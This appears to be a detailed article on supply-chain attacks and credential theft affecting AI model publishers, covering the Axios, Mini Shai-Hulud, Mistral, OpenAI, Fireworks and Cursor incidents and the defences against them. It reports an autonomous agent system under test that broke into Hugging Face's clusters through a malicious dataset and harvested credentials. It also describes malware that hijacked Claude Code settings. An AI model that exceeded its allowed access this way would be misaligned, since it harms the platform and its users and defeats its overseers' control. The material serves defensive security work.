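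The attackers published Axios 1.14.1 at 00:21 UTC and version 0.30.4 about forty minutes later. Both added a dependency with a harmless-looking name, `plain-crypto-js`. According to the security company SOCRadar, its install script put a backdoor on Windows, macOS or Linux and then deleted its own traces, so anyone who checked the package folder later would have seen a clean file. When users reported the problem on the project's GitHub page, the attackers used Saayman's account to delete the reports. Another Axios contributor noticed, told the community and contacted npm, which removed both versions at 03:15, just under three hours after the first was published.

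Google attributes the attack to UNC1069, a North Korean group, according to The Hacker News (2026). Datadog Security Labs is reasonably confident that the attack is unrelated to TeamPCP. So at least two groups were using popular packages to reach developers' machines in the same month.

OpenAI reports in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) that an automated job in its process for signing macOS apps downloaded and ran the malicious Axios 1.14.1. The job had access to the certificate that marks ChatGPT Desktop, Codex and other apps as OpenAI's. OpenAI concluded from the order of the job's steps that the malware probably didn't get the certificate, but the company replaced it anyway. It found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, compromised its systems or intellectual property, or altered its software.

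OpenAI blamed two mistakes in the job's configuration. The job referred to one of its components by a movable tag instead of a commit hash, and it had no minimum age for new packages. OpenAI then sped up its company-wide rollout of a minimum age, but had not finished when Mini Shai-Hulud arrived six weeks later.

### Mistral and OpenAI in May

Mistral publishes SDKs, packages that let programs call its models, on npm and PyPI. In its advisory, Mistral (2026) says the worm led to malicious versions of these packages and that an affected developer device was involved. It doesn't say which credential the worm took from the device.

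On npm, the worm published nine malicious versions of three Mistral packages, but the malware couldn't run because their start-up script pointed to a file that didn't exist. The Python release, `mistralai` 2.4.6, did work, and it stayed on PyPI for about three hours from shortly after midnight UTC on 12 May. On Linux, importing the package downloaded a second program that ran in the background and collected credentials. The attacker named this program `transformers.pyz`, presumably so that anyone who saw it on a machine used for AI work would think of Hugging Face's `transformers` library.

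Mistral says the attack didn't affect its global infrastructure and that earlier versions of the packages are safe. It doesn't mention the weights it publishes or its Hugging Face account. The statement about infrastructure may be meant to cover them, but users can't tell from the advisory whether the developer's device held a hub token.

This attack did not affect LiteLLM, which sends requests to Mistral's models directly over the web and never imports Mistral's package. Doing without an SDK can be a reasonable security decision for a few simple requests, but a team that replaces large packages with its own code will introduce new mistakes.

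At OpenAI the worm reached two employees' devices. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the attacker used them to get into a limited number of internal code repositories that the two employees could access, and took some credentials. Those repositories contained the certificates for signing OpenAI's apps on Windows, macOS and iOS, and the company lists its Android keys as affected too. OpenAI doesn't say outright whether the certificates were among the credentials taken. It replaced them all, and Mac users had until 12 June to update their apps. (How to store signing keys so that a laptop can't reach them is a separate subject.)

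OpenAI again found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, compromised production systems or intellectual property, or altered its software. It also found no malware signed with its certificates and no misuse of the stolen credentials, and says that customers' passwords and API keys weren't affected. These statements carry some weight because OpenAI hired an outside forensics firm and reviewed the record of everything Apple had approved under the old certificate. But most of them mean only that investigators found nothing, which is weaker than proof that nothing happened, and they came just two days after the attack.

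For model publishers, the OpenAI case is perhaps the more worrying one. The worm came in through a library for building web pages, which has nothing to do with machine learning, and reached systems that held the keys used to sign the company's software. A lab's training code may have few JavaScript dependencies, but the engineer who uploads the weights may also maintain a demo website on the same laptop.

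### Editor and agent settings that restart the malware

Removing the bad package did not remove Mini Shai-Hulud, because the worm also changed project settings that many programming tools use to run a command automatically when someone opens a project. Kurmi decrypted the files the worm writes and found two such settings. One makes Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, run the malware at the start of every session. The other makes the code editor VS Code run it whenever someone opens the project folder. According to VentureBeat, a separate analysis by the security company Socket found the same two methods.

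The settings are in the project's `.claude` and `.vscode` folders, outside the folder where npm keeps installed packages. Following the usual advice to delete all packages and reinstall clean ones therefore leaves the settings in place, and the malware will run again the next time the developer starts her agent. On macOS and Linux, the worm also installed a background service that kept watching for GitHub tokens after a restart.

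Teams often commit these folders to version control with the code so that they can share settings. Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* describes how this can spread the malware. When a second developer clones the repository and opens it in Claude Code, the malware starts on her machine too, although she never installed the poisoned package. None of the package controls described below would stop that, because no installer is involved.

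The worm also copied configuration files for the coding agents Claude Code and Kiro, according to Kurmi. VentureBeat notes that these files can hold API keys and tokens for the outside services an agent uses. A single file may hold a developer's credentials for a database, a cloud account and a code host.

The simplest defence is to treat these settings as code. Reviewers should read changes to `.claude` and `.vscode` as carefully as changes to a build script, and should ask why a settings file needs to start a program. Kurmi recommends that developers compare the files with the version in the repository's history after an infection. That works only if the history is clean, so it also helps to check who made the last change. The worm signed some of its commits as "claude" and gave them an ordinary message about updating dependencies.

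### Lockfiles

A lockfile lists the exact version of every package in a project, including indirect dependencies, with a hash of each file. An installer that follows the lockfile fetches the same files every time, much as pinning a revision ensures that a model download always gets the same files. In every incident above, people who installed from a lockfile made before the attack and didn't update it that day would have received a clean version.

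PyPI warns that `pip freeze`, which many people use for this purpose, records versions without hashes. The versions alone would have been enough against these attacks, since each malicious release had a new number. The hashes matter if a mirror or cache serves a different file under the same version number.

Like a model's pin, a lockfile can preserve a bad version. A lockfile updated at noon UTC on 24 March would have recorded the malicious LiteLLM, and every colleague who used it would have installed that version. Lockfiles also don't suit experimental work, where people install a package in a notebook or on a rented GPU machine to see whether it helps. Those installs usually take the newest version, often on machines that hold a hub token and a cloud key.

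### Disabling install scripts

npm can install packages without running their setup scripts. This would have blocked the Axios backdoor and should also have stopped the TanStack packages from starting the worm. Some packages need their scripts, for example to compile a component for the user's machine, so a team that turns scripts off has to keep a list of exceptions.

The setting does much less for Python, the main language of model work.

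| Malicious release | Time available | How the malware started | Would disabling install scripts have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 | At most 2 h 32 min | When the gateway's code ran | No |
| LiteLLM 1.82.8 | At most 2 h 32 min | When Python started | No |
| Axios 1.14.1 | 2 h 54 min | Install script in an added dependency | Yes |
| Mistral's Python SDK 2.4.6 | About 3 h | On import, on Linux | No |

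Python packages can also run code during installation if the installer has to build them from source. A developer can prevent this by telling pip to accept only ready-built packages. But she installs a package in order to import it, and malware can run then instead.

### A minimum release age

With a minimum release age, which PyPI calls a dependency cooldown, the installer ignores any release less than a set number of days old. This relies on someone else discovering any malware before the release is old enough to install.

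A seven-day delay would easily have excluded every malicious release in the table. The longest exposure PyPI reports from March is 3 hours 42 minutes, for telnyx, so even one day would have been enough, with about 20 hours to spare. A one-day delay would also have excluded LiteLLM's October release, which the company had pulled by that evening. PyPI uses three days in its examples, and Kurmi shows StepSecurity's product set to ten. The extra days allow for malware that takes longer to find. These incidents can't show how common such malware is, because people noticed all of them quickly.

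If attackers are already exploiting a flaw in a model server, a strict seven-day delay on new releases leaves the server exposed for a week after its maintainers publish a fix. Teams therefore need exceptions for urgent fixes. PyPI notes that Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose updates automatically, skip the delay for security updates by default. A developer can also set the delay to zero for a single command that names an exact version, but the override applies to the whole command, so it may also let in brand-new versions of the package's dependencies unless a lockfile pins them. Any exception should depend on a published security advisory rather than the release's own description, because an attacker can describe a malicious release as an urgent fix.

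At present, so many people install the latest version immediately that one more team waiting a week makes no difference to how fast malware is found. If everyone waited, malware might go undiscovered for that week, because users do help to find it. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from concerned users, some of whom had presumably installed it. But security companies also scan new releases automatically, and StepSecurity says its scanner flagged the TanStack packages within minutes. That is a vendor's claim about its own product, though PyPI also says it relies on outside researchers who scan regularly.

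A delay protects only the machines that have it. OpenAI says the updated settings would have prevented the download but had not yet reached its two infected devices. The company had known about the problem since the Axios incident and was still fixing it. In a company with 5,000 workstations, a setting that has reached 99% of them leaves 50 unprotected.

### Private mirrors

A private mirror, which is a company's own copy of a registry, addresses this gap. All installs go through it, so administrators can set the delay in one place instead of on every laptop. They can also block a package for everyone within minutes of a warning. Kurmi says customers of StepSecurity's mirror never received the malicious TanStack versions, because the mirror was still holding those versions back when the warnings came.

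A mirror that copies new releases immediately gives no such protection and can prolong an attack. It may keep serving a malicious file after the public registry has deleted it, which is why Mistral tells affected users to check their mirrors, caches and container images. Developers can also bypass a mirror, deliberately or not. The extra dependency in the TanStack packages pointed to GitHub, which a mirror of npm doesn't cover. A mirror that delays new releases would still have stopped the attack by holding back the package that listed the dependency, but a project that installs directly from a GitHub address avoids the delay unless the network blocks such downloads.

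Running a mirror takes regular work, and someone has to be available when a colleague needs a new release the same day. For one person or a small team, a lockfile in each project and a global installer setting that delays new releases by a few days give most of the benefit for perhaps an hour's work. PyPI recommends a global setting over one for each project because it also covers quick, unplanned installs. A mirror becomes worth the work when there are too many machines for anyone to be sure how each is set up.

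## Limiting what a stolen credential can do

Even a careful developer may eventually run malicious code. The damage then depends on which credentials the code can reach and what those credentials still allow when an attacker uses them.

### Where the credentials are

Many command-line tools save credentials as plain text in the developer's home folder so she doesn't have to log in every time. Hugging Face's login command saves the hub token this way, and Amazon's command-line tool keeps cloud keys in a similar file. Any program she runs can normally read both files.

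Tokens also end up in places that aren't meant to store them, such as the terminal's command history, which the Mini Shai-Hulud worm searched. Hugging Face recommends passing tokens through environment variables or files instead of typing them into commands. This keeps them out of the history, but programs started from that terminal inherit its environment variables, and the malware described in earlier sections collected those too. People also often put tokens in notebook cells, where everyone who gets a copy of the notebook can read them.

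Deleting the files isn't always enough, because a running program keeps its secrets in memory. According to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure*, attackers queried a running LiteLLM process for its master key.

Hosted platforms also store copies of access tokens. AMD's AI Workbench, for example, asks for a Hugging Face token when a user sets up a fine-tuning job, stores it on the cluster and lets later jobs reuse it. This is convenient, but the user may forget that the copy exists.

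Prompts sent to AI services can leak secrets as well. UA.News' *Badanie wykryło wycieki sekretów w łańcuchach usług AI* summarises an experiment by the security researcher HD Moore, who planted test credentials in prompts across nearly 2 million requests. Each secret went to one provider in one request, so he could tell where it had leaked. Attackers used hundreds of his Amazon test keys, some within hours, and he found signs of compromise at at least three hosting providers. A developer takes the same risk when she pastes an error log containing a key into a chatbot or lets a coding agent read her settings files.

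### Why a stolen session gets past the second factor

A website checks the password and second factor when someone logs in, then gives the browser a session cookie. The browser sends this cookie with every later request, and the site usually treats whoever sends it as the person who logged in. A thief who copies the cookie can therefore usually get into the account without passing the login check. Access tokens have the same weakness. A program that uses Git sends the hub a token instead of a password, and it can't provide a second factor.

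An attacker can steal a credential without malware. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports on a group that Google tracks as UNC6993, which ran a fake portal for joining a community of language-model users. The group used the portal to trick visitors into pasting data that contained an active access token, which let it bypass passwords and multi-factor login.

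According to Hugging Face's *Advanced Security*, organisations on paid plans can require two-factor login for all members. This is worth turning on because it stops a thief who has only a password. Logging out of a publishing account after each release helps more against a stolen cookie, because on most sites it cancels the session.

### How many hub tokens leak

Lasso Security's count of 1,681 exposed Hugging Face tokens, mentioned earlier, dates from 2023 and is too old to describe the situation now. Newer figures measure somewhat different things. GitGuardian, which sells a tool that searches code for secrets, reports 114 occurrences per million commits in *Hugging Face user access token*, or about one in every 8,800 commits. The same token may appear several times, and some tokens may no longer work.

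*Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) examined 972,546 public AI apps on Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope, and found thousands that leaked credentials. In 936 of them, the developers had followed the platform's instructions by entering each secret in the platform's settings and keeping it out of the code, but the apps still potentially leaked it through runtime logs that anyone could read. For example, an app that prints its settings when it starts can publish its own token in those logs. Gu and colleagues confirmed many of the leaks in these 936 apps by hand, but not all.

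None of these newer figures separates tokens that can write from tokens that can only read. Write access is the bigger danger for people who download models, but a leaked read token can also seriously harm its owner. ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* covers a 2025 search by the security company Wiz, which found leaked secrets at 65% of the 50 AI companies it examined. One secret, a Hugging Face token in a deleted copy of a code repository, still worked and gave access to about a thousand private models.

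### The break-ins of October and November 2026

A developer can also lose a key without making any mistake if attackers break into a platform that stores it. On 30 October 2026, *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026), written for Google-owned Wiz, listed nine AI development platforms that had disclosed security incidents that month. Read and McCarthy had added three more by 3 November. The list reached 14 with an incident disclosed on 5 November, according to the news site Infobae, and later 15, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*.

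McCarthy and Ramati (2026) reported on 23 November, in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, that 20 related incidents had been disclosed since the October post. Adding the original nine gives 29, but "related incidents" may be a broader category than break-ins at AI development platforms.

Wiz found no single flaw behind the attacks. Fireworks, Zeabur and Lightning blamed stolen credentials, Railway blamed a weakness in its build infrastructure, and Warp blamed an outside supplier. In all the public reports, the attackers went for stored environment variables, especially keys for AI models, which they can use or resell at the owner's expense. iTnews reports that the intruder at Railway decrypted the variables of up to about 100,000 workspaces. The intruder also took linked-account tokens from 1,852 users, including tokens for GitHub, so a theft aimed mainly at AI keys can also expose the source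 code used to build a release.

Wiz followed two stolen keys for Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. Both had leaked from one of the breached platforms. The thieves first tested them within 30 minutes of the theft, with a single request during a one-minute sweep through keys from several organisations. For days afterwards, they made only 14 to 120 calls a day with each key, apparently as an automated check that it still worked.

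Heavy use of one key began four days after the first test, with about 800,000 calls in 30 hours. The other key, which had restrictions, turned up after seven days in what looked like a resale operation. That operation made about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours, more than a million of them successful. At list prices, the two cases together probably cost over $100,000.

Owners had several days to notice the theft before the expensive part of the attack, but there were few signs of it. Help Net Security describes another group that tested stolen keys with requests too small to set off the victim's alerts. A spending alert would probably have missed the sweep too, but an alert on the first use from an unfamiliar network might have caught it.

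### Hugging Face's tokens and controls

A hub token's permissions depend on its type (read, write or fine-grained) and on its owner's role in the organisation. Hugging Face's *Access control in organizations* lists four roles: read, contributor, write and admin. Contributors can write to only some of the repositories. Members with the read role can't create a token that changes the organisation's models. Giving that role to people who never publish therefore stops all their tokens from changing the models, including tokens they have forgotten.

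A fine-grained token can still grant broad access. Since July 2026, users have been able to choose from the presets in Hugging Face's *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026), which range from "Read-Only" to "Full Access". A hurried developer who picks "Full Access" gets little of the protection a fine-grained token can offer. Hugging Face also advises creating a separate token for each machine or application, so that users can cancel one without breaking the others.

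By default, an organisation accepts every type of token. Hugging Face's *Tokens Management* describes two stricter policies for organisations on the Team and Enterprise plans. One allows only fine-grained tokens, and the other also requires an administrator to approve each one. The approval rule exempts tokens that administrators create themselves, so a thief using an administrator's session might be able to create a working token without review. It therefore makes sense to have few administrators, and for them to do everyday work from other accounts.

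A narrow scope also works only if every system that accepts the credential enforces it. The Railway intruder took a credential meant for tasks such as uploading container images, but an internal system accepted it as a trusted client and gave him the histories of 353 builds and a copy of the company's source code.

### Short-lived identity

Hub tokens created by hand work until someone revokes them. With short-lived identity, nobody has to store a token at all, because an automated job proves who it is each time and gets a temporary one. Package registries call this trusted publishing, and it works like this:

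1. The maintainer sets a trust policy on the registry or hub in advance, naming the code repository and the automated job that may publish. Larson, of the Python Software Foundation, explains that the registry later checks each request to publish against this policy.
2. When the job runs, it gets an identity token from the build service. As Trail of Bits' *Trusted publishing* (2023) explains, this token states which repository and workflow the job belongs to. The build service signs it, so the job can't simply invent these details.
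3. The job sends the identity token to the registry.
4. The registry checks the signature, compares the details with its policies, and returns an access token that covers only the projects that trust this job.
5. The job uploads its files, and the access token expires soon afterwards.

In June 2026, Hugging Face began letting continuous integration (CI) systems publish models without a stored access token, according to its *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026). Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers* says that a publishing token lasts one hour and covers one repository. Its *Token Exchange for Organizations (RFC 8693)* describes a similar Enterprise feature for people, in which a company's own system issues tokens to its members. An engineer could receive a short-lived token after logging in to her employer's network.

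Cloud services offer the same choice, and many customers still use permanent keys. Voice&Data's *Datadog flags fourfold rise in cloud vulnerabilities amid AI adoption* reports that 17% of organisations using Bedrock and nearly half of those using Google's Gemini have long-lived keys for those services. Datadog, the monitoring company that produced these figures, advises customers to access AI services through the short-lived identity of the program making the request, where the service supports it.

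### A 90-day token and a 15-minute token

Suppose an engineer's laptop holds a token that can write to 30 repositories and that she replaces every 90 days. A release job uses a different token, which can write to one repository and lasts 15 minutes. A thief copies one of the two tokens at a random moment in its lifetime, and nobody revokes it.

If L is the token's lifetime and d is how long the thief waits before trying it, the chance that it still works is (L − d) / L, or zero once d reaches L. The table includes Hugging Face's one-hour token for comparison.

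| Thief's delay | 15-minute token, one repository | One-hour token, one repository | 90-day token, 30 repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 67% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 30 minutes | 0% | 50% | Over 99.9% |
| 4 days | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| 7 days | 0% | 0% | 92% |

After the 30-minute delay, the 15-minute token has always expired. The 90-day token has about 45 days left on average and covers 30 repositories, so the thief can choose among them and wait for a holiday weekend before uploading anything.

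However, the thieves Wiz observed tested their keys within 30 minutes, so the delay may have been much shorter. If a thief waited five minutes, two out of three 15-minute tokens would still work. Wiz's cases involved keys for AI services, and someone publishing a poisoned model may act faster or slower. The narrow scope helps even against a fast thief, who could alter only one repository instead of 30.

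The short token exists only around the time of a release, an advantage the table leaves out. A team that publishes twice a month has a live token for about 30 of the month's 43,000 minutes. An attacker who briefly gets into the release machine between releases will find no token to copy.

These calculations assume that the thief takes the token away and uses it later. Malware that is still active on the machine can use either token immediately. The upload carries a valid token and comes from the usual machine, so there is no obvious reason for the hub to refuse it. When the short token expires, the malware can wait for the next release and use the new token. PyPI's *Security model* adds that someone who intercepts the identity token can keep exchanging it for new access tokens until the identity token expires.

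An attacker may not need access to the machine where the job runs. In a case McCarthy and Ramati investigated, an attacker with stolen code-host credentials created new branches in a company's repositories. The build service ran jobs from these branches, the company's cloud trusted those jobs, and the attacker used them to copy out secrets. The temporary credentials all worked as designed, but the trust policy was too broad. It should have accepted only jobs from a branch that no outsider or employee acting alone can change.

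*Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) describes a similar problem between companies. From 14 to 26 October, an attacker used credentials from an Amazon account associated with Qubole, a data-processing company, to enter the cloud accounts of Qubole's customers. The customers had set up roles that trusted Qubole's account, so whoever controlled that account could access theirs. Short-lived identity replaces stored tokens with permanent trust relationships, which somebody has to review as they would a list of keys.

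### What each defence stops and costs

| Defence | What it stops | What it doesn't stop | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoped token | Use of one stolen token against unrelated repositories | Tampering with the repositories it covers | A few minutes per token, and some failed jobs while the owner works out which permissions they need |
| Hardware key for login | Phishing of passwords and login codes | Theft of cookies and access tokens after login | Usually two keys per person, plus a recovery process for lost ones |
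| Secret store | Malware that searches files, and accidental commits | Theft while a program is using the secret, or a break-in at the store | Changes to scripts, and an extra unlocking step |
| Separate publishing account | Publishing with credentials from an everyday account | Malware on a machine where both accounts are logged in | Switching between accounts, and possibly a paid plan |
| Forced rotation | Use of old, forgotten tokens | A thief who acts before the next replacement | Regular replacement work, and broken jobs when someone misses a copy |

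Hardware keys are small devices that answer a login challenge without revealing the secret inside them. The answer is tied to the real site's address, so an attacker can't reuse one captured by a fake login page. Hardware keys are probably the best defence for logins, but they don't protect write tokens stored in plain text on company laptops, which an attacker can steal and use without logging in.

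A secret store keeps tokens encrypted until a program requests one. It would have defeated the part of Mini Shai-Hulud that searched fixed file locations, provided no old copies of the tokens remained on disk. But many scripts fetch a token from the store and put it into an environment variable, where malware can read it. It is better to fetch the token for one command and discard it when the command ends.

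A separate publishing account is perhaps the most underrated of these measures. An engineer reads mail, installs packages and tries new models every day, but may publish only a few times a month. If her everyday account can only read the laboratory's repositories, an attacker who infects her machine can't get write access on most days. She loses this protection if she stays logged in to the publishing account in the same browser. Enterprise customers can also use the service accounts that Hugging Face (2026) introduced in June. These belong to the organisation, so automated jobs don't have to depend on one employee's token.

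Rotation helps mostly with old tokens. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cloud Vulnerabilities Surge Fourfold in Less Than a Year* (2026) reports Datadog's finding that nearly 30% of Amazon and Google cloud customers using such access keys have some more than three years old. A 90-day limit would end most of that exposure, but the calculation above suggests it would do little against thieves who return after four or seven days. A team with 20 tokens would also have to make about 80 replacements a year.

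Some services now require tokens to expire. CircleCI's *New Expiry Requirements for Personal API Tokens* limits new tokens to one year but exempts existing ones, which people are most likely to have forgotten. The French technology site Clubic reports that GitHub was stricter with npm, revoking old tokens as well as limiting the life of new ones. Clubic also reports that Hugging Face now renews its own administrators' tokens more often. The extra work is sensible there because there are few administrators and a stolen administrator token could do a lot of damage.

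Where a service allows it, an owner can also restrict a token to certain network addresses. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* describes attackers who used a stolen Cloudflare token without this restriction to make about 400 requests for database copies within an hour. Blocking known bad addresses does little good because attackers can use many addresses. Those McCarthy and Ramati tracked used more than 220 against a single target. Allowing only the release server's address works much better, but it doesn't stop malware on that server from using the token.

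The best first step for someone who publishes models alone from a laptop is to delete her general write token. She can keep a read token restricted to the models she downloads, and create a fine-grained write token for a single repository each time she publishes. Deleting that token after the upload takes a minute and gives her much of the benefit of a short-lived token. A team that publishes every week will find this tedious and should move uploads to an automated job with trusted publishing. It should then delete the old write tokens, because a permanent token left on someone's laptop still works after the switch.

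## Isolating the machines that fine-tune and convert models

Fine-tuning and format conversion often run on rented GPU machines or a shared cluster. These machines are harder to protect than an ordinary server, which runs the same few programs every day. A training machine loads base models and datasets from strangers, along with research code that may have just changed. It also has to read large private files and write large results, so it often holds a storage key, a hub token and, on a cluster, a credential for the system that starts jobs. A conversion machine may have to open pickle files all day to convert them to another format.

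Loading a dataset can be risky because its repository can contain a Python loading script, much as a model repository can contain Python files. Attackers can also get in through the software that manages the machines. SC Media's *AI firm Hugging Face discloses leak of secrets on its Spaces platform* mentions attacks in 2024 on Ray, a framework that spreads AI jobs across many computers. Read and McCarthy's list of October 2026 break-ins includes one at Brev, Nvidia's service for renting GPU machines. Intruders were active there from 4 to 20 October and may have obtained SSH keys for customers' virtual machines, though Nvidia found no evidence of misuse.

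### Two weaknesses in Hugging Face's processing of uploads

In February 2024 HiddenLayer demonstrated an attack on a service that Hugging Face ran to convert PyTorch models to safetensors. When a user entered the name of a repository, the service loaded its pickle file, saved the weights in the new format and sent them to the owner as a pull request, a proposed change the owner can accept or reject. These requests came from an official account named SFconvertbot.

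HiddenLayer demonstrated that a malicious pickle file could take over the service and steal the bot's token. An attacker with that token could have proposed changes to any repository on the hub under a name that owners trusted, and could have altered other people's models during conversion. No real attack of this kind is known.

Hugging Face's conversion script now loads PyTorch files with the `weights_only` restriction. In 2025 PyTorch's developers disclosed that a crafted file could still run code despite this restriction in version 2.5.1 and earlier. The conversion service ran on Spaces, where Hugging Face also changed how secrets are handled after a separate leak in 2024. It removed tokens belonging to whole organisations and added a key management service, according to SC Media.

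Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion that month by an autonomous agent system, which OpenAI (2026) later identified as its own models under test. The agents used a malicious dataset to run code on a worker, part of the system that processes datasets for the hub. They did this through a dataset loader that accepted remote code and through template injection, in which software treats text from a configuration file as a template and carries out the instructions hidden in it.

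From the worker, the agents gained control of the underlying cluster machine. They collected cloud and cluster credentials there and used them to enter several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, and was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected partner or customer data.

Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered public models, datasets or Spaces. It made a stronger statement about its container images and published packages, which it had "verified clean". The difference is understandable, because checking a few packages against their source is far easier than checking every model on the hub, but it leaves users with less assurance about the models than about the software. The company advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity.

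Hugging Face closed both code paths, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. It also tightened the rules on which workloads may start in its clusters, and changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes, any day of the week. Closing the code paths matters least in the long run, because software that reads complicated files from strangers will probably have another flaw. How far the next intrusion spreads will depend more on which credentials a worker's machine holds.

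During the investigation, Hugging Face tried to use commercial language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the services blocked its requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware, which also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving the company. A team that expects to analyse logs this way should choose and test a local model beforehand.

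### The two Fireworks breaches

Fireworks AI runs open-weight models for more than 10,000 customers and trains models on their data. On 6 October 2026 it detected that someone had used internal Fireworks credentials to read the environment variables of evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that the company said in a bulletin that it had found no evidence of access to models, training data or prompts. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) dates the bulletin to 9 October.

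The second breach began on 23 October, when attackers broke into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day they used the provider to reach those machines and ran an unauthorised workload that exposed more customer data, according to the company's updated bulletin of 9 November, reported by Greig (2026) in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Fireworks noticed the same day. 杨 adds that Fireworks has seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since 25 October.

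That bulletin changed the description of what the attackers had accessed. It listed account and billing information and, for a small number of customers, secrets, datasets and unfinished model weights, which were probably snapshots from the customers' own fine-tuning jobs. The reports describe access to the weights but don't mention tampering, so this is one of the few public cases of unreleased weights being exposed.

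Reports differ on which breach exposed the datasets and weights. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal, connects them to the first. If so, the October bulletin did not cover the most sensitive part of the loss. Greig describes the first breach as a theft of secrets and billing data and places the datasets in the second. Both accounts could be partly right, because an unnamed person told Bloomberg that the second breach also involved tens of thousands of files, some with customer data.

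Fireworks found no evidence that prompts or answers had leaked from its inference service, which by default doesn't keep them. But Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, lost transcripts of its customers' AI chats. Notion had used Fireworks to classify these chats for a feature called Insights and had stored files there. A promise not to retain live requests doesn't cover data a customer uploads for a job.

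Uber was affected too. The Russian business publication Инк reports that Uber is notifying nearly 150,000 drivers about stolen names, addresses, birth dates and licence numbers.

After the data had been taken, Fireworks replaced credentials, removed unnecessary permissions and temporarily switched off self-service dataset uploads and downloads for batch inference and training. It also made the sensible change of moving some training jobs to an environment with extra network and storage protection.

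### From a Fireworks key to Cursor's marketplace

The company that makes the AI code editor Cursor was another Fireworks customer. It published its own account on 13 November, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026). The attack started with an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, but it isn't clear which Fireworks breach exposed the key.

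The key opened a read-only storage bucket through which Cursor shared data with Fireworks. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* describes the contents as records of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025, by users who had not turned on Privacy Mode and whose data Cursor could use for training. The records included code and conversations in which some people had left working credentials.

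The attackers used those credentials to enter online services that Cursor uses internally. There they found archived code repositories, some customer-support data and more credentials that users had sent to the support team. Cursor noticed the activity, cancelled the Fireworks key and replaced the exposed credentials. By then the attackers had a credential that could publish extensions, as TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* explains.

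On 29 October the attackers used it to place altered copies of Claude Code's editor extension in the cache that supplies Cursor's extension marketplace. Rojas (2026) reports in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, citing the company's times, that the copies were available from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time and that up to 5,000 developers were exposed. The attackers did not need an Anthropic account because they replaced the extension in the cache.

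The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026), the code added the attackers' SSH key to the user's account and opened a connection they could use to reach the machine. It also sent them the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like credentials. The attackers could use these names to choose which machines to access. The backdoor probably failed on many Macs and Windows computers because it needed administrator rights to turn on SSH.

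Help Net Security, citing the researchers who found the extension, reported that it was on Open VSX, a public extension site. Cursor later concluded that neither Open VSX nor Anthropic's original extension had been compromised. Cursor is in a better position to know because it could examine its own cache.

The Fireworks key already had fairly narrow access. It couldn't change the training data, and it opened a bucket that Cursor had set aside for sharing. It still led to a malicious release because the data contained other credentials. According to TecnoAndroid, exposed API credentials affected fewer than 0.01% of customers, so even a few secrets in a dataset can be enough for an attack. Teams should scan training data for credentials before uploading it and cancel any they find, because deleting a key from a file doesn't stop the key from working.

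Fireworks, Notion and Cursor all had to widen their first accounts:

| Company | Earlier account | Later account |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 October: environment variables of evaluation jobs, with no evidence of access to models or training data | 9 November: also billing data, datasets and unfinished weights, and a second breach |
| Notion | 2 November: only synthetic test data | 8 November: real chat transcripts |
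| Cursor | 30 October: a malicious extension | 13 November: also agent session records, internal services and customer credentials |

The Notion dates come from UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*. In *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*, Arghire (2026) puts the loss at fewer than 1% of workspaces. Business Standard's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* (2026) includes Cursor's first statement. None of this shows that the companies hid anything, since investigators learn more as they go. But a customer who relied on the 9 October bulletin would have learned only a month later that datasets and weights might be affected. It is safer to assume from the first notice that attackers copied everything the affected system could read.

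### A separate machine for each job

A training machine will sometimes run malicious code, however careful its owners are. The design below is meant to limit what that code can steal and prevent it from publishing anything.

Each job runs on a fresh machine that starts from a known image and is deleted when the job ends, so malware can't remain there until the next job or read files left by the last one. The main drawback is the time each new machine spends downloading the model. An 8-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight is 16 gigabytes and takes about two minutes to download over a one-gigabit connection. A 70-billion-parameter model takes almost 19 minutes, so a team that works with large models will want a read-only cache nearby.

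A separate fetching service downloads the model, dataset and software packages, then checks each file against a hash in the job description. The training machine never contacts the hub, so it doesn't need a hub token. As with a pinned model, a matching hash doesn't show that a file is safe.

The machine holds no permanent credentials, only a short-lived identity that can read its inputs and write to one output folder. Administrators should also block the internal address where many clouds provide credentials to any program that requests them, unless the job needs that address.

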